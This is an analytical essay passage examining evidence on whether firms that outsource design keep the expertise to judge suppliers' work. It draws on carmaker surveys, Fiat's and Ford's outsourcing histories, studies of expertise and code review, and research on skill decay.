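Knowledge made more difference when the technology was new to the supplier. In the draft, new technology added 0.683 to the coefficient for component knowledge (standard error 0.352) and 0.579 to the one for architectural knowledge (0.476). The first was significant only at the 10% level, and the second was not significant. In the final version, the component effect is twice the architectural one in standardized units. Takeishi interprets this to mean that the supplier can provide the component knowledge when the technology is established, but when it is new, the supplier doesn't have all the answers either and the two firms have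 to work them out together.

Another sales manager described a carmaker, "Automaker X", that had recently begun to leave more of the design to suppliers. The manager said it could not evaluate the part as well as leading carmakers could, or deal with the latest technology in it, and had always installed new kinds of parts later than they did. But a supplier may be quick to call a customer ignorant for declining to buy its newest product.

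Takeishi concludes that architectural knowledge is what a carmaker needs for regular projects, and that it needs both kinds for innovative ones.

### How much the survey can support

The survey is better evidence that knowledge helps than that one kind helps more than the other. In the draft, the architectural coefficient is 0.058 larger than the component coefficient. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.081² + 0.095²), or about 0.12, so the two kinds of knowledge could easily matter equally. The same is true for projects with new technology, where the gap between the two added effects is about 0.10 and its standard error is about 0.6.

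The 0.173 is also an average over all 45 projects, including those with new technology. When the regression lets the effect of knowledge vary with how new the technology is, the baseline coefficient for architectural knowledge falls to 0.092 (standard error 0.082) and is no longer significant. The baseline coefficient for component knowledge falls to 0.019 (standard error 0.089), which fits Takeishi's view that carmakers can manage without it in regular projects. But with so few projects, an estimate near zero does not rule out a useful effect.

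Nine of the fifteen suppliers Takeishi approached agreed to take part, and they chose the projects themselves, so they may have picked the ones that went well. The same person usually rated both the customer's knowledge and the finished design, and someone who remembered a project fondly might have rated both generously. Because the survey covered each project only once, it cannot show that knowledge caused the better designs. Carmakers may instead assign their best engineers to the parts they care about most.

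One weakness of Takeishi's study may instead make knowledge look less useful than it is. One of the factors he held constant includes whether the carmaker examined the supplier's first price estimate carefully and whether its early requirements took account of neighboring parts. Knowledgeable buyers are probably more likely to do both, so holding this factor constant may hide some of the benefit of knowledge.

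Finally, the survey measured the quality of designs, not the accuracy of anyone's judgment. A well-informed carmaker might get a better part because it wrote a better specification, caught mistakes, or helped the supplier solve a problem. These are different rungs on Fine and Whitney's ladder, and the survey does not separate them.

### Losing both kinds at once

A more serious problem for the proposal is that a firm might be unable to give up one kind of knowledge and keep the other. In a separate survey in March 1999, Japanese suppliers rated how much their main customer knew about a part, from 1 (not very much) to 5 (very much). The average ratings in Takeishi's draft were as follows.

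| Who designed the part | Answers | Component knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| The carmaker in outline, the supplier in detail (black box) | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| The supplier | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

Carmakers unsurprisingly knew less about parts that suppliers designed. They also had less architectural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how the parts fit together, even though coordinating the parts remained largely their own job. Takeishi suggests that in an integral product like a car, some architectural knowledge is intertwined with component knowledge and moves to the supplier with it.

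The table compares different parts at one time, so it does not show any carmaker losing knowledge. Carmakers may leave design to suppliers for the parts they never knew much about. The bottom row is also based on just six answers. But Takeishi interviewed an engineer who had seen a carmaker lose knowledge. The firm had handed over the design of some parts to suppliers and got very good designs for a few years. Then, "as our engineers' knowledge about the component faded away", the designs did not keep improving as the firm had expected. The engineer thought the best designs came when both the carmaker and the supplier had extensive knowledge.

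This is one person's recollection, but it suggests a reason to distrust early results from outsourcing. A firm that has just stopped designing a part still employs the people who used to design it. Their knowledge improves the first few outsourced designs, so the firm could easily conclude that it never needed to design the part itself.

### Why architectural knowledge goes stale

Even if a firm forgets nothing, its architectural knowledge can go out of date. Henderson and Clark attribute this to how firms store the knowledge. Once an industry has settled on a standard design, engineers stop debating how the parts should fit together, and the answer becomes part of the firm's routine. In a company that makes fans, the people who design motors and the people who design blades might meet every week, because those parts affect each other. The people who design the controls might learn to ask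 about a motor's torque and power but not about what it is made of. These habits save a lot of time, and they work as long as the parts stay much the same, even if nobody remembers the reasons for them.

In the 1970s, for example, one carmaker's engineers designed a hood in a new high-strength steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. They used their traditional methods, and in tests the hood vibrated along with the engine. It turned out that those methods worked well with traditional steel, "although no one knew quite why". Changing only the hood's material had upset its relationship with the engine. Similarly, when jet engines arrived, the established aircraft makers understood that they would have to learn about the engines, but not how the engines would change the way the rest of the plane had to work. This helped Boeing become the leader.

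Suppose the carmaker had bought the hood from a supplier. The supplier would have known the steel was different, but perhaps not how the engine shook. The carmaker would have known about the engine, but would have had no reason to mention vibration in its specification, because hoods had never caused problems before. Both firms could have done their jobs properly and the hood would still have vibrated. A test could reveal the vibration, as it did in the real case, but finding out why the new steel behaved differently would still take knowledge of the hood as well as the car.

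This may be why component knowledge seemed to matter more in Takeishi's projects with new technology. It is also why keeping only the knowledge that regular projects require is risky. A carmaker that loses its component knowledge over ten years of regular projects will not have it when a supplier proposes a new material and the carmaker has to decide whether to accept it.

Incuba's experience also suggests that engineers build the two kinds of knowledge together. The company had to rethink the architecture of its main product to make it 30% faster and 30% cheaper to produce. It hoped to save effort by developing architectural and component knowledge separately, but Tuna and colleagues found that it could not fully separate them. The engineers started with functions, moved on to the components that would perform them, and only then put together the whole system. They learned how the parts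 affected one another by exploring causes and effects within the components as well as between them. This was one company working with its own engineers, but the two kinds of knowledge seem unlikely to be easier to separate when the engineers work for different firms.

### Memory chips and exhaust fumes

If architectural knowledge becomes outdated because the links between parts change, firms that buy a part should have the most trouble when those changes happen. Kapoor and Adner found this in a study of 36 memory chip makers across 12 generations of chips from 1974 to 2005. Some firms made their own masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and others bought them. For each generation, Kapoor and Adner measured how long after the industry's first shipment each firm shipped its own chip. They used the number of a firm's recent patents on masks and resists to measure its component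 knowledge, and adjusted for some kinds of firm being more likely than others to make masks.

In a 2009 version of the study, firms that made masks shipped about 2.5 quarters earlier than firms that bought them when the new chip required only better components, and 5 quarters earlier when it also required new links between the components. These figures are for firms with average component knowledge. For buyers whose knowledge of both masks and resists was one standard deviation higher, the lags fell to 1 and 2.7 quarters, respectively. Industry sales of one generation of chips averaged $497 million a quarter in its first two years, so these differences were worth a lot of money.

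Component knowledge made up for much, but not all, of the disadvantage of buying masks. No firm made its own resist, and a technical manager at one large chipmaker said that buying it without any expertise would be "a disaster for developing the new technology". A manager at a firm that bought its components said that expertise helped in choosing suppliers but was more valuable for monitoring their work and writing contracts.

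These results weaken the case for keeping only knowledge of the architecture, since buyers fell furthest behind when the architecture changed, and knowing about the components helped them catch up. The results are less informative about whether a firm can judge work that it has completely stopped doing. Patents come from research, so a chipmaker with many patents on masks was still doing some of the work, even if it did not manufacture the masks. Being early to market is also an imperfect measure of good judgment, because it depends on other things too.

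Carmakers and their suppliers seem to have extended their knowledge when the technology became uncertain. Lee and Veloso (2008), in *Interfirm innovation under uncertainty*, sorted emission control patents from 1970 to 1998 into component and architectural inventions. Suppliers produced most of the component inventions and carmakers led on the architectural ones, which largely fits the proposal. But when the government set emission rules that forced firms to develop new technology, carmakers' and suppliers' knowledge overlapped more.

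The suppliers clearly moved into architectural inventions in these periods, but it is less clear that the carmakers moved into components. *Knowledge-partitioning and inter-firm innovation*, an earlier conference paper by Lee and Veloso, reported that carmakers did so whenever they faced uncertainty. The journal article makes a weaker claim, because carmakers' inventions were shifting towards components over the whole period, and uncertainty made a difference only relative to that trend. The patents show what firms thought worth inventing, but they don't show whether this inventing made the firms better judges of their suppliers' work.

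### Holding on to both

One carmaker in Takeishi's survey scored higher than the others on both kinds of knowledge, although it outsourced the design of the same kinds of parts to the same suppliers. It had a firm policy of moving its engineers between parts so that they learned how the parts affected each other. Apart from specialists, engineers who had never moved could not become managers. Other carmakers also wanted to move their engineers around, but gave in when department heads objected to losing experienced people.

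Moving engineers around could have left them with only shallow knowledge of each part, so the firm also took steps to protect component knowledge. Engineers usually moved within one area, such as the chassis, and those who wanted to stay with one part could take a separate career path as specialists. The firm kept design standards and reports on know-how for newcomers. It also ran training classes on particular parts, which the other carmakers did not. When Takeishi asked another carmaker how its engineers learned about a part that was new to them, the answer was "They learn from suppliers." An engineer who has learned from a supplier how to recognize a good part is poorly placed to judge that supplier's work.

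Takeishi admits that none of this fully explains how engineers come to understand a part without designing it. Interviews suggested that questioning suppliers closely and solving problems with them helped. Some carmakers also used "shadow engineering", in which their own engineers do part of the supplier's task. A firm that depends on this practice to preserve its knowledge is still doing some of the design work.

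## What happened when carmakers' engineers stopped designing parts?

In the 1990s Fiat tried to keep its knowledge of how a car's parts work together while leaving the design of most parts to suppliers. It stepped up outsourcing from 1996, and by the end of the decade suppliers were engineering up to 85% of a new car, measured by value. Few carmakers went so far. Fiat's managers began to consider reversing the strategy around 2000, and in 2004 the company came close to bankruptcy.

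The fullest account is Becker and Zirpoli's *Beyond product architecture* (2011). Between 1997 and 2008, Becker and Zirpoli taped 77 interviews, about 145 hours in all, with managers and engineers at Fiat, its two research centers and 16 of its main suppliers. Many of the Fiat and supplier staff dealt with each other daily or weekly, so the researchers could check one side's version of a project against the other's.

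### What Fiat handed over

Fiat wanted to tie up less money in research and development and to use what suppliers knew about new technologies, especially electronics. It kept the definition of the car's architecture, the engine, most of the assembly and little else. Suppliers took over whole systems, such as the brakes, the dashboard, the air conditioning, and the seat belts and airbags. (The published accounts disagree about the suspension, which is on the list of outsourced systems in 2011 and among the exceptions in 2017.)

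The 85% figure somewhat overstates how much of the design work left the Fiat group, because it includes work by suppliers Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli (Becker and Zirpoli 2017).

### From vague specifications to late redesign

About 3,200 people at Fiat worked on new cars, but once suppliers did most of the designing, its engineers mainly managed projects. Fiat also outsourced the same parts on every model, so its engineers never designed those parts, even occasionally. For example, suppliers designed the dashboards for all of its cars.

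According to Becker and Zirpoli, the engineers on these projects ended up with only "a very vague idea" of how to design the parts they had to fit together, so their specifications were vague and incomplete. Some specifications also required better performance than the car needed, which raised the cost of the parts suppliers designed. Buyers of machine tools make the same mistake when they demand "impossible" accuracy.

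A vague specification leaves decisions to whoever does the design. The suppliers' engineers gained day-to-day control of the projects, and they knew their own systems well but were not responsible for the whole car. One of them told Becker and Zirpoli that a person who has never designed a complex component will never "really control what we do".

Fiat then discovered the gaps in its specifications when the cars did not perform as it wanted. Suppose Fiat orders door seals and specifies their dimensions and how long they must last, but not how much force it should take to shut the door. The supplier chooses a stiff seal, which meets the specification. Fiat's engineers learn that the door is hard to shut when they first try it on a prototype. By then another supplier has designed the latch, and changing either part means new drawings, new tools and an argument over who pays. Fiat went through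 many redesigns of this general kind, and had to coordinate each one with its suppliers and negotiate the cost. Launches slipped, and the cars had difficulty breaking even.

Fiat had tried the usual remedy, putting its engineers and the supplier's on the same team in the same office, but this didn't prevent the problem. Becker and Zirpoli explain that engineers who are busy managing a project, and don't have serious technical discussions with the supplier's engineers, learn little from sitting next to them. Takeishi's interviews suggested that engineers can learn about a part by questioning suppliers closely, but only if they have time and know enough to ask good questions.

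### How electronics tied the parts together

Fiat also stopped designing parts at a bad time, because electronics was making the parts of a car more dependent on one another. Before this change, for example, engineers designed the fuel and air intake, the engine and the exhaust one after another, in separate groups. A supplier could improve the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust gases, largely on its own, and the carmaker needed to know little about how it worked.

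Then carmakers added oxygen sensors and electronic control units. The common type of converter works well only if the engine burns fuel and air in close to the right proportion. A sensor measures how much oxygen is left in the exhaust, and software uses the reading to adjust the fuel supply. That changes the exhaust, which changes the next reading. Because the parts form a loop, an engineer who alters the converter or the sensor may also have to alter the software, and with it the way the engine runs. The buyer has to understand the whole loop to specify any one of these parts well.

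Fiat had organized its work as if the car were modular. In 2006 its Director of Vehicle Concept and Integration told Becker and Zirpoli that it was "naïve" to think a firm could integrate a system without knowing its components in detail. The director thought people who had never designed a component would struggle to understand "the subtle interactions with the rest of the vehicle".

The director's view contradicts Hewlett-Packard's view of its disk drive. But electronics also makes the case harder to interpret. Fiat's managers said they needed to recover some skills that had eroded and to acquire new ones, such as electronics. In electronics, Fiat was in much the same position as Toyota before it opened its Hirose plant, so some of Fiat's trouble is evidence about buyers who never did the work, not about buyers who stopped. Becker and Zirpoli do not estimate how much of the trouble came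 from lost skills and how much from skills Fiat never had.

### Most of the cars worked in the end

Fiat's engineers had usually fixed most of a car's performance problems by the time it went on sale, whereas a firm that had completely lost its judgment would presumably launch bad cars without knowing it. Becker and Zirpoli therefore separate product performance, which is how well the car works, from project performance, which is how much time and money it takes to get there. They found that outsourcing mainly damaged project performance.

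Fiat could still tell when a car fell short, since somebody had to notice each fault before the firm could order a redesign. It had become worse at writing specifications and at judging designs that nobody had built yet. The case is therefore consistent with a weaker form of the view that judging takes less expertise than doing, because Fiat's remaining staff could verify a finished car. But they could do so only after the suppliers had spent the money, when mistakes cost the most to correct.

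Even this reassuring result deserves some caution, because it comes from interviews and Becker and Zirpoli do not back it with warranty claims or customers' ratings. Fiat's engineers could not have told an interviewer about faults they had failed to notice.

### Experts who were not on the projects

During the years of heaviest outsourcing, Fiat's research centers still employed people with deep knowledge of the components. Together they covered all the technologies in a car, and Becker and Zirpoli think they could have guided the suppliers. So Fiat as a company still knew how its parts worked, but the people who dealt with suppliers on each new car did not.

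Becker and Zirpoli explain this by the kind of knowledge a project needs. An engineer may understand how a car's computer works and still be unable to tell the supplier how to make it work with everything else in a particular model. They think engineers learn this only by designing systems for real cars. If they are right, a firm cannot preserve its ability to judge suppliers' work by keeping a few experts in a laboratory.

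A simpler explanation is that the experts were not there when the decisions were made. If that was the main problem, Fiat could have solved much of it by moving them onto the projects. Fiat did start moving people more often between the research centers, the engineering department and Magneti Marelli, but it was also taking design work back at the time, so it is unclear from this case which change helped more.

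Fiat may also have had people who could judge suppliers but lacked the power to act on their judgment. *Organising new product development* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2003) describes a unit that Fiat set up in its 1996 reorganization to manage component development. The unit seemed to have the technical and marketing skills for the job. But it could not freely choose suppliers or manage the relationship with them, because the purchasing department, whose task was to get lower prices and better quality, had more power. A firm in this position may buy a poor design even though its engineers know it is poor.

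The unit did little to preserve component knowledge either. Its engineers were supposed to bring this knowledge together, but the unit had outside firms develop around 80% of the components, which helped to disperse it.

### Designing one car in each segment

Fiat first hired people with the skills it lacked and cut the share of design work it outsourced to about 50%. Its managers wanted to take back more, but one said in 2006 that they had "no money and no time". The company found a way around these constraints in 2005, after appointing a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer.

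It began by asking two questions about each system: how much it affects the qualities that customers care about, and how closely it depends on the rest of the car. In the example Becker and Zirpoli give, the suspension scores high on both, so Fiat should design it. Brakes matter a lot to customers but depend less on other parts, so Fiat can write a very detailed specification and let a supplier do the design. Air conditioning scores low on both and needs only a broad specification. (The advice on brakes assumes that Fiat can write a very detailed specification for a system it doesn't design, which is roughly what it had failed to do in the 1990s.)

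Fiat did not have enough engineers to design all the important systems for every car, so it designed them for one car in each market segment, which it called the template. Suppliers still took part, but Fiat's engineers designed these systems themselves and made them work together. The template was a real model that Fiat sold. Other firms could then develop later models in the segment, sometimes entire cars, by reusing the template's solutions or scaling them up or down. Fiat also introduced a new kind of contract that paid suppliers to teach Fiat's engineers specific things.

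Becker and Zirpoli report that Fiat then wrote better and more detailed specifications, including for the cars it outsourced. This is the case's most direct evidence that doing the work improves judgment. But newly hired engineers may have brought the knowledge with them, as they may have at Toyota's electronics plant.

Development also became faster. Some projects that would once have taken 26 months took 18, and a few took 15. The Fiat Bravo took 18 months, eight fewer than the Fiat Stilo, which Becker and Zirpoli treat as its template.

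The comparison between the Stilo and the Bravo is weak evidence. Fiat launched the Stilo in 2001, four years before it adopted the template system, so it developed the car while outsourcing was near its peak. If the Stilo was not a true template, the Bravo's engineers had no in-house design of the new kind to learn from. If it was one, the Bravo would have been quicker to develop anyway, because its engineers could reuse finished solutions. Becker and Zirpoli mention similar lead times for the Lancia Delta and the Dodge Dart, but these were also later variants. A fairer test would compare the Stilo with the Alfa Romeo Giulietta, which replaced it as the segment's template about ten years later.

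Computer simulation is another likely reason for the shorter lead times. Over about ten years, the number of prototypes Fiat built for a new car fell from 215 to 24. Becker and Zirpoli call simulation a key enabling factor, and they also credit the reuse of standard parts. They do not separate these effects from the effect of what Fiat's engineers learned.

### How much doing is enough?

In their 2017 article, Becker and Zirpoli conclude that "learning once in a while is sufficient". If they are right, a firm could outsource most of its design work and still judge it well by occasionally doing a complete job itself.

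Fiat went from doing perhaps 15% of the design work to doing about half, if the two figures measure the same thing. Its engineers therefore got a lot of practice in addition to the templates, even though Becker and Zirpoli say Fiat recovered without bringing much work back in-house. The case doesn't show that a firm could judge its suppliers well by doing 15% of the work and adding a template every few years.

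It is also unclear how often "once in a while" is. The Giulietta replaced the Stilo as the template for its segment after about ten years. If a firm sells cars in five segments, replaces each template once a decade and staggers them, it starts a new one every two years on average, and its engineers can move from one to the next. But Fiat does not design the same systems for every template. It designs the suspension for a sports car, where customers notice the handling, but not for a small, fuel-efficient car. A suspension engineer might therefore wait much longer than two years between designs.

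Fiat's cars may also fall behind if the technology changes quickly, because Fiat keeps using a template's solutions until it designs the next template.

### One firm with many problems

Becker and Zirpoli call outsourcing the main cause of Fiat's slow and costly projects, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that it caused the problem at least to some degree. Many other things at Fiat could have delayed projects. It reorganized its product development in 1991 and 1996 and made more changes in 2001 and 2002. In 2000 it allied with General Motors, and the two firms merged their work on engines and transmissions and their purchasing in Europe and Latin America. Fiat's market share and range of models were also shrinking. Lack of money could have been a cause of the thin engineering staff as well as a result of the late launches.

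The most quotable interviews date from 2006 and 2007, when the outcome was already known. By then Fiat had new leaders and a new system, so the interviewees had some reason to blame the old strategy.

Hindsight cannot explain everything, though, because Becker and Zirpoli gave their warning before the near-bankruptcy and the repair. Drawing on interviews from 1998 to 2001, they wrote in *Organising new product development* that Fiat appeared to be "in danger of hollowing out its knowledge-base", which could leave it unable to evaluate parts. They reasoned that suppliers would learn by doing the design while Fiat would not, so the gap between them would widen. They did not measure what Fiat's engineers knew, then or later, but the later interviews bear out their prediction.

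Several publications describe the same firm, Fiat, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. Fiat is both the "Alpha" in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* and the unnamed "major European automotive manufacturer" in Zirpoli and Becker's *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011). Their 2017 article cites both papers as accounts of Fiat's problem.

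Zirpoli and Camuffo's *Persistent integrality* (2009), a study of two other carmakers, gives some independent support for the claim that cars are hard to divide cleanly. The researchers followed a supplier that was developing air conditioning for competing vans from two European firms, one of which they call ALPHA, though it does not seem to be Fiat. They picked air conditioning because it is one of the most modular systems in a vehicle, and found that the carmakers and the supplier still had to cooperate closely. How the companies cooperated depended partly on the technical skills the carmaker had built up. The researchers interviewed only the supplier's managers, and the study does not show what happens when a carmaker loses those skills.

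### Ford takes work back

American engineers had similar worries at the time. In a 2001 survey in WardsAuto, a trade publication, 59% of carmakers' engineers rated outsourced engineering below their own company's. Half knew of a new vehicle that was late because a supplier could not do the work on time or to specification. One engineer at General Motors wrote that engineering there was becoming "more of a 'program management' task" and doubted that the firm was keeping enough technical expertise. Something close to this happened at Fiat. The survey is weak evidence about quality, though, because WardsAuto did not say how many people answered, many of them may have had the same late vehicle in mind, and engineers have an obvious reason to dislike outsourcing.

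Ford reached a similar conclusion after a run of recalls. In 2001 it recalled 1.3 million vehicles for faulty seat belt buckles and another million for a faulty switch in the wiper motor, and initially blamed suppliers. By late 2002 its managers were telling suppliers that Ford had relied on them too much for engineering. WardsAuto listed nine areas in which Ford planned to do more of the engineering itself, including brakes, seats and electrical systems. For brakes, Ford had previously described how the vehicle should perform and let the supplier define the system. It now planned to define the system itself and ask brake makers to quote for it.

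Will Boddie, who ran Ford's engineering in North America, said that Ford had misjudged how good its suppliers' engineers were. Deciding who is qualified to bid is the lowest rung on Fine and Whitney's ladder, so Ford's judgment failed by even the lowest standard. But this doesn't show that Ford chose badly because its own engineers had stopped designing. Ford and other carmakers had asked suppliers to take on work they had never done before, and another Ford executive called the poor results "a fault of the process".

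Some failures in this period had little to do with component knowledge. WardsAuto describes an unnamed American vehicle for which Denso designed a window motor that needed 8 volts. Somebody later changed the length of a wire, and only 6 volts reached the door. Nobody told Denso, and even the carmaker's chief engineer for the door did not know. Denso had to redesign the motor. The carmaker could still have made this mistake with expert motor designers on its staff, because nobody there kept track of how the parts affected one another.

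Ford's recalls fell from 28 in 2001 to 16 in 2002, but bringing engineering back cannot explain the drop, since the first vehicles under the new policy were not due until 2005 or 2006. Ford also wanted to control costs as well as improve quality. When it later brought the design of its North American seats in-house, with more than 300 designers and engineers, a spokesman told AI Online's *100 + 10* that Ford had lost the ability to control its sourcing "in the most cost effective manner". Its main suppliers had been choosing the smaller firms that made the parts inside a seat, and Ford wanted to choose them and negotiate the prices itself.

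Other American carmakers did not follow. Chrysler was planning to outsource more. General Motors said it had worried about losing its engineering skills in the early days of outsourcing, but had been careful about which parts of the vehicle it took risks with.

Ford chose brakes partly because it still had many good brake engineers, though it had moved them to other jobs. Boddie thought it would not be very difficult to bring them together again. The plan depended on them remembering enough about brakes.

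## Do people judge worse if they have never done the work, or have stopped?

At Fiat and Ford, the effects of lost skill are hard to separate from those of new electronics, a shortage of money and repeated reorganization. Individuals are easier to study because a researcher can show the same work to someone who has done that kind of work and someone who has not, and see who judges it better. But few researchers have done exactly this, and most research on lost skill measures whether people can still do a job rather than whether they can still judge it.

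### Talking like a physicist

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as the collision of two stars. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with other sociologists. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector, but he could hold his own in conversation about the physics over lunch.

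Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field gained by talking with its practitioners. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of peer review and review committees, whose members often have to assess work outside their own specialty. Collins claimed in an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that people with this expertise "can't do the stuff" but can make judgments that are "on a par". If he is right, a firm could stop designing a part and still judge it well, as long as its staff kept talking to people who design it.

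Collins tested himself with an imitation game, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares to the Turing test. A gravitational-wave physicist asked seven technical questions, which a second physicist and Collins each answered in writing. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the real physicist.

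This is an impressive result for a sociologist, but it rests on one set of seven questions. The questions also tested whether Collins could give answers that sounded right to physicists, and he had spent years listening to them discuss such things. A reviewer of a new design, however, has to judge something nobody has discussed yet.

The same researchers' work on color-blind people shows that someone can talk convincingly about something they can't judge. Color-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about color, so Collins expected them to pass for people with normal vision when questioned about it, and they did. But a color-blind person who passes this test may still be unable to pick the ripe tomatoes out of a crate by eye.

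Collins's own fluency seems not to have been enough when he went beyond what physicists had told him. *Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2016) mentions his "futile" attempt to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which put him at odds with the physicists and led to a heated argument.

### A sociologist marks the physicists

In 2015 Collins took a second test, and this time he also acted as a judge. A physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, one of which asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid underground. Nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups of markers scored the 72 answers in random order, from 1 (does not know the field) to 4 (knows it), so each person could get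 at most 32 points. The average totals were as follows:

| Who marked the answers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 physicists from unrelated fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
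| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |

Collins again answered nearly as well as the specialists. The bottom row matters more to a firm because it shows him judging. He scored the gravitational-wave physicists ten points higher than the astronomers, and the specialists' scores for the two groups differed by eight points. So Collins, who had never done the work, could tell insiders from outsiders about as well as people who did it every day.

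The two physicists from unrelated fields were much worse at this. Their marks for the groups differed by only four points, and one of them marked almost at random. The astronomers' answers were not much better than the social scientists', even though one astronomer had attended seminars on gravitational waves and read papers on them for review committees. Collins had gained more from years of talking to the right specialists than these people had from years of doing a different kind of physics. This should worry any firm that thinks a good engineer can review work from any supplier.

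The test was very small, however, and Collins was marking questions he had answered himself four months earlier. The specialists also already agreed on most of the answers. And the test measured whether he could tell experts from non-experts, which is a different task from finding the mistake in an expert's work. It is some evidence that such a judge can decide who is qualified to bid, the lowest rung on Fine and Whitney's ladder, but much weaker evidence that he would notice that a qualified supplier's brake design will overheat.

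### Judges who can do the skill

Gymnastics allows a more direct comparison, because some judges can perform the skill they are scoring and others cannot. In one experiment, 58 judges watched videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could do it on the beam themselves judged it better than those who could not.

But *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* reports an experiment that found no such advantage. Judges with a higher license did better than those with a lower one, but being able to perform the skill made no difference to how well either group judged. Judges who could perform it did look in different places from those who could not. Their gaze was much like that of highly licensed judges, except that they paid more attention to the feet.

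Both experiments measured judging, but they leave the question open. Judges who can do a move on the beam may also have spent longer in the sport, which could explain their advantage in the first experiment. Every participant was also a trained judge, so the experiments tested only whether doing the skill helps people who already have a good deal of practice at judging.

### Reviewing code

Evidence from software suggests that practice at judging work may matter more than practice at doing it. Before programmers at Microsoft add a change to a product, their colleagues read and comment on it. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, asked seven developers which comments had helped them, and used the answers to build a program that separates useful comments from useless ones. It does this mainly by checking whether the author then changed the code within a line of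 the comment. To test the program, they asked five developers to rate 125 comments on their own code. The program classified 105 of these as useful, and the developers agreed on 91 of them. Bosu and colleagues then ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects.

Code reviewers' comments on a file were more often useful if the reviewer had changed that file at least once. For the search engine Bing, for example, 71% of comments from these reviewers were useful, compared with 60% from reviewers who had never changed the file. For the email server Exchange, the figures were 63% and 62%. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once, which fits Becker and Zirpoli's view that occasional practice is enough.

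Having reviewed the file before made a bigger difference. Between 65% and 71% of comments from people who had reviewed it before were useful, compared with 32% to 37% from people reviewing it for the first time. The proportion rose until about the fifth review and then leveled off.

Everyone in the data was employed to work on software, so the comparison is between people who knew a particular file and people who did not. It doesn't show that a firm's engineers can keep their judgment by reviewing designs and never making one. Bosu and colleagues also suspect that many teams make newcomers review a file before changing it. If so, most people who had changed a file had also reviewed it, and the two kinds of experience are hard to separate. First-time reviewers ask more questions, and the program usually counted questions as useless. The proportion of useful comments also leaves out every flaw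 that nobody commented on, and a buyer should worry most about those flaws.

### An experiment on doing and judging

In both the gymnastics and code review studies, people chose whether to do the work, which is a weakness. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) avoided this by assigning people at random. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for handling several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked, and the rest wrote the code themselves. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

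Those who had worked by hand averaged 67% on the quiz, and those who had used AI averaged 50%, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz concentrated on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to check AI-written code. The gap was widest on finding errors. The quiz therefore mostly measured the ability to judge code, and the people who had done the work themselves were better at it.

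Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to find errors by making more of them. That would help explain why doing the work might improve judgment, and why watching a supplier succeed might be a poor substitute.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also let the AI write the code but then questioned it until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to prove anything, and their members chose their own approach. Still, the pattern fits what carmakers told Takeishi, that engineers can learn about a part by questioning the supplier closely.

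The participants were beginners with Trio, so the experiment is more relevant to people who have never done the work than to people who have stopped. It also tested them within minutes, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month.

### How fast people lose a skill

Ford's brake engineers had done the work for years before they moved to other jobs. Psychologists have studied what happens to skills that people stop using, though mostly skills simpler than theirs. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who did not use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when researchers measured accuracy, about 13 months when they measured speed, and about 11 months when they measured a mixture of the two.

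An earlier meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) found almost no loss of skill within a day of training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If performance follows a bell curve, that would take an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of the original group. But Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, notes that only 2% of the 1998 results came from gaps of more than a year, while 51% came from gaps of a week or less. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues included no gaps longer than 180 days. Tatel's own work added many longer studies, but psychologists have still seldom examined gaps as long as that of a firm that has outsourced a part for ten years.

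Both of the older meta-analyses also found that people forgot mainly mental skills faster than mainly physical ones, so design engineers may lose their skills faster than people who do physical work.

All these studies begin when training ends, so an engineer with twenty years of practice may well keep more skill than they suggest. They also measure how well people perform a task. Tatel deliberately excluded tests that only require recognizing the right answer, because someone may recognize a correct movement without being able to produce it. That is sensible in a study of performance, but recognition is the ability a firm hopes to keep when it outsources. The 6.5-month figure therefore doesn't show that a reviewer loses half of their judgment in that time.

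Older experiments on relearning are more encouraging for Ford. In the early 1900s a few psychologists used themselves and their colleagues as subjects. One of them, Swift, learned to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and started again. Another typed again after a break of 25 years, and once more in his eighties. People in these studies usually could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it. So Boddie's brake engineers did not have to remember everything, as long as Ford gave them time to catch up before they judged a supplier's design.

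### What Collins forgot

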